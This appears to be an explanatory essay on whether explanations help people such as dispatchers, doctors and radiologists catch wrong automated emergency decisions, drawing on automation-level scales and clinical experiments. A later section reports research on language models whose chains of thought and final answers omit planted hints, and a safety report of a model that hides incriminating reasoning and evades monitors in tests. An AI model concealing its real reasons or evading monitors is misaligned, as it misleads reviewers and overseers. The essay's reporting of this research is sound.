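# Using explanations to check automated emergency decisions before action

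## What is a check before action, and what does an explanation add to it?

A check before action is a step in which a person, the reviewer, can approve, change or reject an automated decision before it takes effect. Emergency services, hospitals and police forces have reason to want this step when software ranks calls, recommends treatment or proposes sending armed officers, because a mistake in these decisions can be impossible to undo. Some systems also give the reviewer an explanation, which here means whatever the system displays about why it reached a particular decision. The explanation is meant to help the reviewer notice a wrong decision.

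In an invented case, a man of 61 who is having a heart attack rings the emergency number about pain in his chest. He says that the pain started after supper and that he has had heartburn for years, and he talks in full sentences. He also mentions that his left arm feels heavy, but the speech-recognition software misses this because the line crackles. The dispatch software wrongly ranks the call as non-urgent, which means that a nurse will ring him back within two hours and no ambulance will leave now. A dispatcher has 30 seconds to decide whether to approve the ranking.

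The software first turns the call's audio into text and picks out the facts it can use (the input). From these it calculates a 12% chance that the call is urgent, which is below the 20% threshold, so it ranks the call as non-urgent (the decision). It then holds the ranking, so the call doesn't yet enter the nurse's callback queue. The dispatcher's screen displays the ranking with an explanation. To review it, she may read the screen, recall what she heard or ask the caller another question. The call joins the queue if she approves the ranking, and an ambulance leaves if she rejects it.

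*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a tool that developers trained and tested on calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical dispatch centre. A neural network transcribed each call, and a classifier predicted from the text whether it concerned a cardiac arrest. If the classifier predicted one, the tool alerted the dispatcher. The tool gave no explanation, and dispatchers were free to ignore it.

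### Advice, approval, veto and action without review

The Copenhagen alert was advice, a weaker arrangement than the one in the invented case. The usual vocabulary for such differences comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. It sets out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone. Later versions differ in wording and length. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives ten levels, and *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) gives nine. Levels 4 to 7 are numbered the same in both, and the check before action falls in that range.

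| Level | What the computer does | In the dispatch example | If the dispatcher does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: advice | Recommends one option | The screen suggests "non-urgent" and the dispatcher enters a rank herself | The call stays unranked |
| 5: approval | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The dispatcher presses a key and the call joins the callback queue | The call stays unranked |
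| 6: veto window | Carries out its recommendation after a fixed time unless the person stops it | The dispatcher has 30 seconds to stop the ranking | The call joins the callback queue |
| 7: action without review | Acts, then informs the person | The call is in the callback queue before the dispatcher sees it | The call remains in the callback queue |

Levels 5 and 6 can look identical on a screen, with the same countdown and buttons, but if the dispatcher does nothing, the ranking takes effect at level 6 and not at level 5. The invented case is at level 5. What should happen to the caller if the 30 seconds run out is a separate design decision. At level 7, she can correct the ranking only after it has taken effect.

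A reviewer may also have more than two options. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) presents a shorter scale for data-science software, which includes a level at which the human approves or changes the system's suggestion before it runs. The dispatcher could change the suggestion to an intermediate rank when she has doubts but no firm reason to send an ambulance.

The numbers are a rough guide to how much room for judgement a person has. Inagaki puts the airliner collision-avoidance system TCAS at level 4, because it can only issue instructions such as "climb" and cannot fly the aircraft. But pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, and may disregard the instruction when they are certain it is wrong. Although the instruction is formally advice, in practice it leaves less room for judgement than a 30-second approval step.

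The scale was a response to the idea that a system is either automated or not, and according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction* it was not meant in the original paper as guidance for designers. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting", arguing that a single line from human control to computer control leaves out designs with a lot of both. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a refinement that is more relevant here. They split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

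In the invented case, the dispatcher's approval covers only the last two stages. Nobody reviewed the transcription or the scoring, and the transcription left out the heavy arm. A system can therefore have a real approval step that relies on material nobody has checked.

### What the reviewer sees

Explanations can answer different questions, and *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* lists five: what the system can do, how it does it, why it gave this output, what would have happened if something had been different, and how confident it is. A dispatcher with a call on hold mostly needs the "why" and the "what if".

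Suppose the software works by adding points. It starts at −0.5. Chest pain adds 2.0, onset after a meal subtracts 1.5, a history of heartburn subtracts 1.1, and talking in full sentences subtracts 0.9. The total is −2.0, which the standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^2.0), converts into the 12% chance of urgency. An explanation by input weights shows these contributions on the screen: *chest pain +2.0, after a meal −1.5, heartburn −1.1, full sentences −0.9*.

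The list describes the calculation exactly if the system computes a simple sum, but usually not if it is a neural network. LIME, a common method, builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for inputs close to the case being explained, then reports the simple model's weights. Hildt warns that the result may not accurately represent the inner workings of the original model. An explanation is faithful only if it describes what actually produced the decision, so an approximation can be unfaithful.

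A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have led to a different decision, such as *with arm pain, this call would rank as urgent*. If arm pain is worth 1.6 points, the total rises to −0.4 and the chance of urgency to 40%, well above the threshold. This explanation happens to help the dispatcher, since she may remember a mention of arm pain or can ask about it. However, Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that a counterfactual lets a person ask why another option is not the best answer but gives no reasons why that option might be right.

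An explanation by similar cases compares the call with earlier ones, as in *of the 20 most similar past calls, 19 needed no ambulance*. Nearest-neighbour models decide by this comparison. With any other model, a designer has added the cases afterwards as illustrations. An explanation can also be a rule, such as *if the pain began after a meal, and the caller has a history of heartburn and talks in full sentences, then rank as non-urgent*. The rule is the actual reason for the decision only if the program runs on such rules, and is otherwise a paraphrase.

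A written rationale gives the reasons in ordinary sentences: *The pain began after a meal in a man with long-standing heartburn who can talk in full sentences, which suggests indigestion.* It is the easiest kind of explanation to read but the least closely tied to the calculation, because a text generator can produce a plausible sentence about the call whether or not the facts it cites influenced the score.

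All five concern one call. A description of the whole system would instead cover every call: *across all calls, the software relies most on breathing, consciousness and chest pain, and it misses 5 urgent calls in 100*. Hildt calls the first kind local explainability and the second global explainability. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, illustrate the difference with laboratory tests. Doctors know which chemical reactions make a test work, but they cannot explain any individual result. With software, they often can get an explanation of an individual result, which Amann and colleagues consider useful for checking that result for signs of error, such as a patient whose features are unusual for the system.

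The dispatcher needs the explanation of this call because she must decide how to respond to it. The general description also helps, because it lets her make better use of that explanation. If she knows that the speech recognition does badly on a poor line, the crackle gives her a reason to doubt a list of inputs that otherwise looks complete.

### Two ways for the reviewer to be wrong

Miller separates two judgements that a person makes when software offers a recommendation. One is about the world, such as what is wrong with this man, and the other is about whether the tool's reasoning is sound. An explanation bears directly on the judgement about the tool, but whether to send an ambulance depends on the judgement about the man. Verification, which means testing a decision against evidence that the reviewer can see independently, connects the two. A reviewer who asks the caller about his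 arm is verifying the decision, while one who merely finds the sentence about indigestion convincing is not.

Whatever route she takes, the dispatcher can mistakenly approve a wrong ranking or reject a right one. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the wrong-rejection rate is the share of right decisions that the reviewer rejects.

An invented example shows why both are necessary. Of 1,000 calls that the software ranks as non-urgent, 50 are actually urgent. The dispatcher rejects 30 of those 50 rankings, a catch rate of 60%. She also rejects 95 of the 950 correct rankings, a wrong-rejection rate of 10%. Her check reduces the number of people in danger who wait for a nurse to call from 50 to 20, but it also results in 95 unnecessary ambulance trips.

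If an explanation raises her catch rate to 80% but merely by making her warier of everything, so that her wrong-rejection rate also rises to 30%, she catches 10 more urgent calls and sends 190 more unnecessary ambulances. She could have caught 100% of the urgent calls without an explanation by rejecting every ranking. An explanation improves her discrimination only when it helps her tell wrong decisions from right ones, and an experiment that reports only one of the two rates cannot show whether it did.

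Over-reliance means accepting a system's decision or advice when it is wrong. Miller notes that researchers often attribute it to automation bias, in which people assume the machine is right because it is a machine. For emergencies, it is more useful to define automation bias more widely, as the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of it, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Automation bias is only one possible cause of over-reliance. A dispatcher who asked about the arm, misheard the answer and approved the ranking has over-relied on the software, even though she did look for evidence.

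The part about silence covers cases in which no advice appears. Sheridan recounts the 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco, in which the autothrottle changed to a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. Neither the two pilots nor the observer with them noticed the change, the speed fell, and the aircraft hit the seawall. The accident report listed reliance on automation as a cause, along with expectancy, workload and fatigue, so the crash illustrates the danger but doesn't show how much the bias contributed.

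### From MYCIN to the 30-second hold

Explanations for human reviewers date back about half a century. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used if-then rules to help doctors choose antimicrobial drugs for patients with meningitis or bacteria in the blood. A doctor could ask "how" to see the rules that had led to a conclusion. When the program requested information, the doctor could ask "why" to see the rules that could use the answer. If the dispatch software worked like this and prompted the dispatcher to ask about arm pain, "why" would display the rule that makes chest pain with arm pain urgent. These answers were accurate about the program's steps, but they left out the medical reasons for the rules.

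*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, opens with the claim that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Acceptance was a sensible aim for MYCIN, a consultation program that doctors might otherwise have ignored, but it is a poor test of a check before action. If an explanation makes the dispatcher more willing to accept every ranking, right or wrong, the catch rate goes down.

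The doctor could also go on asking "how" and "why", but the dispatcher has only 30 seconds. At four words a second, she needs about five seconds to read the written rationale about indigestion, which seems acceptable. Asking a frightened man a question and waiting for his answer could easily take fifteen, and she cannot listen properly while she reads. Sheridan similarly worries about whether air traffic controllers will have time to drop another task, understand the situation, decide and reach the aircraft when an alert calls them back to the screen. He writes that people need time to work out what has gone wrong, in some cases much longer than the designers expect.

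A longer hold would give her that time, but it would also delay correct decisions. If the next caller's husband has collapsed and the software correctly ranks the call as a cardiac arrest, no ambulance is on its way while the dispatcher reads the explanation.

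## Which wrong decisions can an explanation reveal?

Reading an explanation delays a dispatcher by seconds, so it is worthwhile only if the explanation can expose the mistake, and that depends on where the mistake came from. The software may have used a wrong fact, drawn a wrong conclusion from true facts, applied a goal or rule that doesn't fit the decision, or lacked a fact that would have changed the result.

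A second invented system makes these easier to compare. Like the first, it adds up points, but it uses whole numbers and scores what the call-taker has typed in. Every call starts with 20 points and needs 50 to rank as urgent.

### A wrong input

A woman rings about her mother, who is 90, has chest pain and is short of breath. The call-taker types the age as 9.

| | Age entered as 9 | True age, 90 |
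|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 | 20 |
| Chest pain | +25 | +25 |
| Breathlessness | +15 | +15 |
| Age | −20 | +10 |
| Total | 40: non-urgent | 70: urgent |

The explanation shows *age 9: −20*. A dispatcher who has just heard a middle-aged woman talk about her mother will probably notice the wrong age. She needs only a rough idea of the patient's age, not medical knowledge or an understanding of how the software arrived at its weights. Few errors are easier to catch with an explanation, because one wrong line accounts for the whole error and the reviewer already knows the fact that contradicts it.

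The list is much less useful without that fact. A supervisor who approves rankings from a queue without hearing the calls sees a 9-year-old with chest pain, which is unusual but not absurd.

An input can also be a caller's opinion. Callers often offer their own diagnosis, such as "it is probably just stress", and *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) warns that large language models tend to accept such premises. It cites a benchmark of 10,932 questions with misleading medical context, on which average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the question contained a plausible falsehood. A written rationale that blames stress would at least make the premise visible. But the dispatcher heard the same claim from the caller, so her memory of the call will seem to confirm it, and to check it she would have to ask herself how the caller knows.

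### A wrong inference

Software can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct facts, usually because it learned a pattern that held in its training data but fails elsewhere. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that was very good at identifying high-risk patients from X-ray images there, but whose performance collapsed outside the hospital. Mount Sinai had used one particular X-ray machine only for its high-risk intensive-care patients, and the model had learned to recognise the machine. An explanation that highlights the influential parts of an image would show traces of the machine, which anyone who can read an X-ray would recognise as unrelated to the patient's lungs.

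That works because the clue is obviously irrelevant. An error is much harder to see when the inputs that lead to it look like good reasons. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) shows this in an experiment with 600 people recruited online. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a recommendation from software. Six of the recommendations were wrong, and all six followed gender stereotypes by labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

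A third of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw highlights on the words that most influenced one of two models. One model used only words relevant to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used only words that predict gender, including pronouns and "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". Both models made the same 14 recommendations, so the participants' decisions could differ only because of the explanations.

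Neither explanation made participants more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time without an explanation, 56.9% with the job-relevant words and 58.0% with the gendered words, and chance could produce differences of this size. People who saw the gendered words rejected more recommendations than those who saw the job-relevant words, but they rejected right ones as well as wrong ones. People who saw the job-relevant words corrected fewer of the errors about men than people who saw no explanation. Participants also rated the model with the job-relevant words as considerably fairer than the one with the gendered words (3.5 out of 5, against 2.5), although the two made identical recommendations.

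The highlighting was also faithful, because Schoeffer and colleagues chose simple models that the explanations would match. The biased errors therefore persisted even though participants saw an accurate account of what had produced them. The participants were lay people, and the researchers had removed biographies that were too easy, so professionals might do better on ordinary cases. Even so, it's hard to see how one biography could reveal this bias, which appears when error rates are compared across many men and women. Explanations that address fairness itself may be more useful, and *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in parole decisions.

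A dispatch score could have the same problem. Suppose past dispatchers wrote "anxious" more often about women with chest pain than about men, and ranked those calls lower. Software trained on their rankings might display *anxious: −15*. A dispatcher would take that for a medical reason and could notice the error only if she already knew about the past dispatchers' habit.

### A wrong goal or rule

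Sometimes the software correctly answers the question it was built for, but the reviewer has a different question. The best-known medical example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one program learned readable rules from the data, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

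The data did contain that pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but using it to decide who needed that care could have sent home patients whose survival depended on it. Caruana (2022) makes the same point in lecture slides about a later pneumonia model, which he considers good enough for a health insurer but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

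The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they still decided against their most accurate models, which were neural networks, because they couldn't tell what else those had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment and so appeared safer than they were. On one dataset, the neural networks ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the logistic regression that the researchers used instead.

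Caruana and colleagues then trained a newer kind of model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, and a person can inspect, delete or redraw any curve. The asthma pattern appeared again, as did similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these had the same cause.

Researchers caught the error by reading the rules and curves of whole models, with no deadline, before any patient's care depended on them. At the bedside, the same model might show a doctor the line *asthma: lowers risk*, and she could well object. To do so, she would need to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and it would help a great deal to know that the score predicts deaths among patients who received the usual treatment. Otherwise she may take the line as a real finding that she didn't know about. A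 dispatch score trained on deaths could rank severe allergic reactions low for the same reason, if ambulance crews usually reach those patients quickly and treat them well.

### Missing information

Now suppose a father calls the dispatch centre about his daughter, who really is 9. She has chest pain and shortness of breath, and she fainted while running. The call-taker enters everything except the fainting, which would have added 25 points, bringing the score to 65 and making the call urgent.

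The screen shows a base of 20, +25 for chest pain, +15 for breathlessness, −20 for age and a total of 40. It showed the same for the 90-year-old with the mistyped age, but here every line is true. To catch the error, the dispatcher must notice that a line is missing, so she has to remember the fainting and know that the software counts it. If the father never mentioned it, she needs enough medical knowledge to ask about it.

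Software can also treat missing data as a reason for a decision. In the pneumonia data, a zero meant that a test had not been done or that its result had been assumed to be normal. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a zero. Caruana and colleagues' model treated a missing blood urea test (a measure of kidney function, among other things) as a sign of lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. An explanation for a patient without the test could therefore list a reassuring result. A doctor would recognise a zero as impossible, but the explanation might show her only *blood urea: lowers risk*.

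A screen that also lists empty fields, such as *fainting: not asked*, would show some of these gaps, but only for facts that the designers thought to include.

### Can the reviewer check the answer?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2022) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their main example, software reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and it draws the path as an explanation. A person might need minutes to find a path but only seconds to follow one. If the drawn path runs through a wall, she ignores it and solves the maze herself. She can benefit from this even if the software makes more mistakes than she does. In the experiments that Fok and Weld survey, explanations clearly made a person and software together better than either alone only when they allowed such a check.

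A small change to the task can make a drawn path much less useful for checking an answer. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest path, a path drawn to one exit does little to show that the answer is right. Fok and Weld expect that a person would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

Input weights are usually no better than that single path. They describe how the software reached its answer but don't establish that the answer is correct. A reviewer feels confirmed when the weights match her intuition, and she may explain away the difference when they don't. Software can also make a bad decision for a credible reason. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, point out that a helpful-looking explanation then does harm because it supports the wrong answer. A reviewer can also reject a correct ranking because the stated reason for it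 is bad.

Emergency decisions are only partly like the maze. The dispatcher can confirm with one question that the old woman is 90, but this verifies an input, not the ranking. Nobody on the phone can see whether she is having a heart attack, and the hospital may need hours to find out. If software proposes sending armed police because *the caller reported a gun*, the reviewer can replay the recording to confirm that the caller said so, but she can't confirm that there is a gun.

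The right answer may be a matter of opinion even after the event. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven language models on 39,375 cases from a Greek hospital and judged each answer against the urgency level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned. The two best models matched the physician's level 61.7% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be the physicians' mistakes, since even trained triage nurses may misclassify a substantial minority of patients, according to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*.

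Fok and Weld object to judging a person's reliance on software by the outcome. They would ask whether the person or the software was more likely to be right, given the information available at the time. This standard seems fairer to a dispatcher whose low-risk caller collapses an hour later, but it requires her to have a realistic idea of how often the software is wrong on similar calls.

Another difficulty in medical dispatch is that explanations are easiest to verify when the software would send an ambulance and hardest when it would hold one back, which is when a mistake leaves a sick person waiting. One fact can be enough to justify an urgent ranking. If the explanation is *patient not breathing*, the dispatcher can ask the caller to look again. But no single fact can justify a non-urgent ranking, because that depends on the absence of everything dangerous. The maze has the same problem,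 since a valid path proves that there is a solution but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues for this reason that the confidence that matters in triage is confidence that the dangerous alternatives have been ruled out.

### Reasons that did not produce the decision

Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful to how the software reached its answer. Someone who can follow the path through the maze doesn't need to know how the software found it. This seems right for mazes, but a dispatcher who can't verify the answer has to rely partly on whether the reasons are good, so it matters a great deal whether they are the reasons the software actually used.

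A list of input weights can add up to a neural network's score and still mispredict how the score would change if an input changed, because the network may not simply add the inputs' effects. Suppose that a network starts every call at 30 points. Chest pain alone adds 10 and breathlessness alone adds 10, but together they add 50, for a total of 80. A list of weights has to divide the 50 between them, say 25 each. If the dispatcher then learns that the patient isn't breathless, she would use the list to subtract 25 and get 55, which is still urgent. The network's score would actually fall to 40, which is non-urgent. Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. Schoeffer and colleagues cite several demonstrations that people can design them to hide a model's use of sensitive information.

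A written rationale can be even less closely tied to the decision it explains. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) gives the example of a clinic that decides which chest-pain patients to fast-track. If the clinic uses a simple linear score, changing one blood result from "pending" to "elevated" changes the total by a known amount. A chatbot's rationale would also change, but staff couldn't reliably tell from it how the new result affected the recommendation.

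Researchers test for this by planting an influence and looking for it in the model's explanation. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available language models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint about the answer, such as a user's stated opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model had acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Depending on the model, it did so 39.7% to 89.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same method on two models and found rates of 25% and 39%.

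Another of Young's results is more worrying for a reviewer, because a dispatcher with 30 seconds would be reading the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. When the hint was a user's opinion, the chain of thought acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. If a call-taker types "probably indigestion" and the model agrees, the rationale may cite the meal and the heartburn without mentioning that the call-taker's remark determined the answer.

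The percentages come from exam questions with planted hints, so they don't apply to emergency calls. They also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

A correct answer can come with an explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested models on 150 medical licensing questions, found that a model's answers can be consistent, and agree with those of other models, even when its stated reasoning was made up after the fact. A reviewer therefore can't infer from a model's good track record that its rationale is faithful, and she can't tell by reading the rationale closely either. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that the only way to measure faithfulness is to intervene, for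 instance by removing one step of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

Some systems do well on this kind of test. *TRIAGE* (2026) presents a language-model system that predicts patients' risk from their measurements and writes a rationale. For 1,000 patients, the researchers erased measurements that the rationale had cited and ran the model again. Its predictions moved further from the originals as the researchers erased more of these measurements. Erasing the same number of measurements at random barely changed the predictions. Developers can run such a test before anyone uses the system, but a dispatcher can't run it during a call.

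Newer models won't necessarily solve the problem by themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, says that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. So the result isn't evidence that Astra would mislead a dispatcher in ordinary use. But OpenAI concludes that it needs ways of auditing its models beyond reading their chains of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's new architecture, mainly because they feared that other companies would take the technique further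 and build models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

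## Do explanations help reviewers reject wrong advice when time is not short?

An explanation that exposes a mistake is useful only if the reviewer notices the mistake and acts on it. Several experiments have tested whether people do so without a tight deadline. Explanations ought to help more under these conditions, since a doctor with five minutes for a patient can study a screen that a dispatcher with 30 seconds can barely skim.

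The results are easy to misread because they can combine two effects. Comparing people who receive a recommendation with people who decide alone shows the effect of the advice. Comparing people who receive the same recommendation with and without reasons shows what the explanation adds. If a study compares only explained advice with no advice, readers may blame the explanation for harm that the advice would have done anyway.

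### How strongly wrong advice pulls experts

Wrong advice can do a lot of damage even when it comes without an explanation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

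The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the images with a correct suggestion but only 19.8% of those with a wrong one. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience therefore helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, chose the wrong category for more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion.

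These figures compare the radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done on the 12 images without advice. They also don't show whether explanations helped. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, the interface had a heat map that radiologists could turn off, but the reported results don't compare their performance with and without it. Dratsch suggests in the release that teaching users how a system reasons might reduce the bias.

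A smaller experiment, published in July 2026, does include unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that 10 readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. On the 14 cases where the tool raised a false alarm, however, the readers were right more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%).

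So the readers were most vulnerable when the tool marked nothing, which is the part of automation bias that matters most for a non-urgent ranking. This is hard for an explanation to fix, because a tool can give a reason for a mark on an image but usually displays nothing for the reader to question when it has made no mark.

These results don't show that the advice is harmful on balance, because in both experiments the researchers chose cases with far more errors than a useful product would make. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and did 44% less reading. The trial tested the whole screening arrangement, so it can't isolate the effect of any explanation. Sánchez also judges the evidence that relying on AI harms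 performance to be weaker than the evidence that AI helps in screening, because the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

### What an explanation adds to wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects. They asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician decided 5 cases alone and 12 with a recommendation, and a third of the recommendations were wrong. Five specialists had scored every drug for every patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst), and a clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs they chose.

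Each recommendation came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. A placebo explanation said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A feature-based explanation highlighted four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. A rule-based explanation listed prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Clinicians working alone scored 0.357. Their scores with recommendations were as follows.

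| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians' accuracy was 0.095 lower with wrong advice and a feature-based explanation than with no advice. Wrong advice without an explanation lowered accuracy by 0.059, and with the explanation it was a further 0.036 lower. Jacobs and colleagues found the 0.095 difference statistically significant but found no significant differences among the kinds of explanation. This is good evidence that listing features did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, but only weak evidence that it made their decisions less accurate.

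Prescribing rules had the best score with wrong advice, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, a plausible reason is that rules help a doctor judge the drug, whereas a list of influential features describes the software. For example, one wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, and a rule could state which drugs suit such patients.

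Over-reliance was only part of the problem in the study, because the clinicians also rejected a lot of good advice. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 with recommendations, almost exactly what they scored without them. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they weren't familiar with it at all. Sánchez describes a similar result from a randomised trial in which doctors solved diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

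The antidepressant explanations may not have revealed what was wrong with the drug. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations more fairly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to receive software predictions with or without an explanation. The clinicians had to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Each saw two cases without predictions and six with them, and three of the six predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

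One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its explanation was a heat map laid over the chest X-ray. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the map highlights the bones instead of the lungs, and bone density reveals a patient's age. As with the Mount Sinai X-ray model, clinicians ought to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant.

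Heat maps mostly didn't help the clinicians reject biased predictions. Without predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one. The heat map thus recovered an estimated 2.3 points (the published figures are rounded), with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A gain of 7.2 points would have restored more than half of the lost accuracy, so the trial doesn't prove that heat maps are useless. It does show that a visibly irrelevant explanation isn't enough to restore clinicians to the accuracy they had alone.

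With the standard model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. These estimates are also too imprecise to show whether the heat maps made a difference.

Jabbour's account, quoted by the University of Michigan, is that a clinician has to understand both the model's explanation and what it conveys. A heat map shows where the model found something but not what it found there. A clinician could mistake a bright patch over a collarbone for an imprecise marking of the lung beneath it, and nothing on the image would show that the model was estimating age.

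People may also be influenced more by whether advice comes with reasons than by how good those reasons are. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but good and bad explanations had about the same effect. Training reviewers to recognise bad reasons may not be enough, since Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors who had been taught about AI were still misled by its errors.

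### Where intensive-care doctors looked

Nagendran and colleagues recorded doctors' eye movements to find out whether they use explanations when they reject dangerous advice. The experiment took place in a simulated intensive-care ward with a mannequin patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the treatment decisions from the same experiment.

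Without time pressure, 38 doctors each treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They examined each patient and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, which was safe for four patients and unsafe for two. The doctors could then change their doses, and they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to administer it. That question makes the experiment unusually close to a check before action.

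The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The more widely quoted figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior doctor would have stopped the unsafe advice.

Every recommendation came with four explanations: a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death, the five most important inputs, and the three past cases that had most influenced the system. Every doctor saw all four, so there was no comparison group without explanations, and the high catch rate can't be attributed to the explanations.

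The eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations rose only from 75 to 94. That difference could be chance, but with so few doctors the experiment could easily have missed a real increase. The doctors also didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice.

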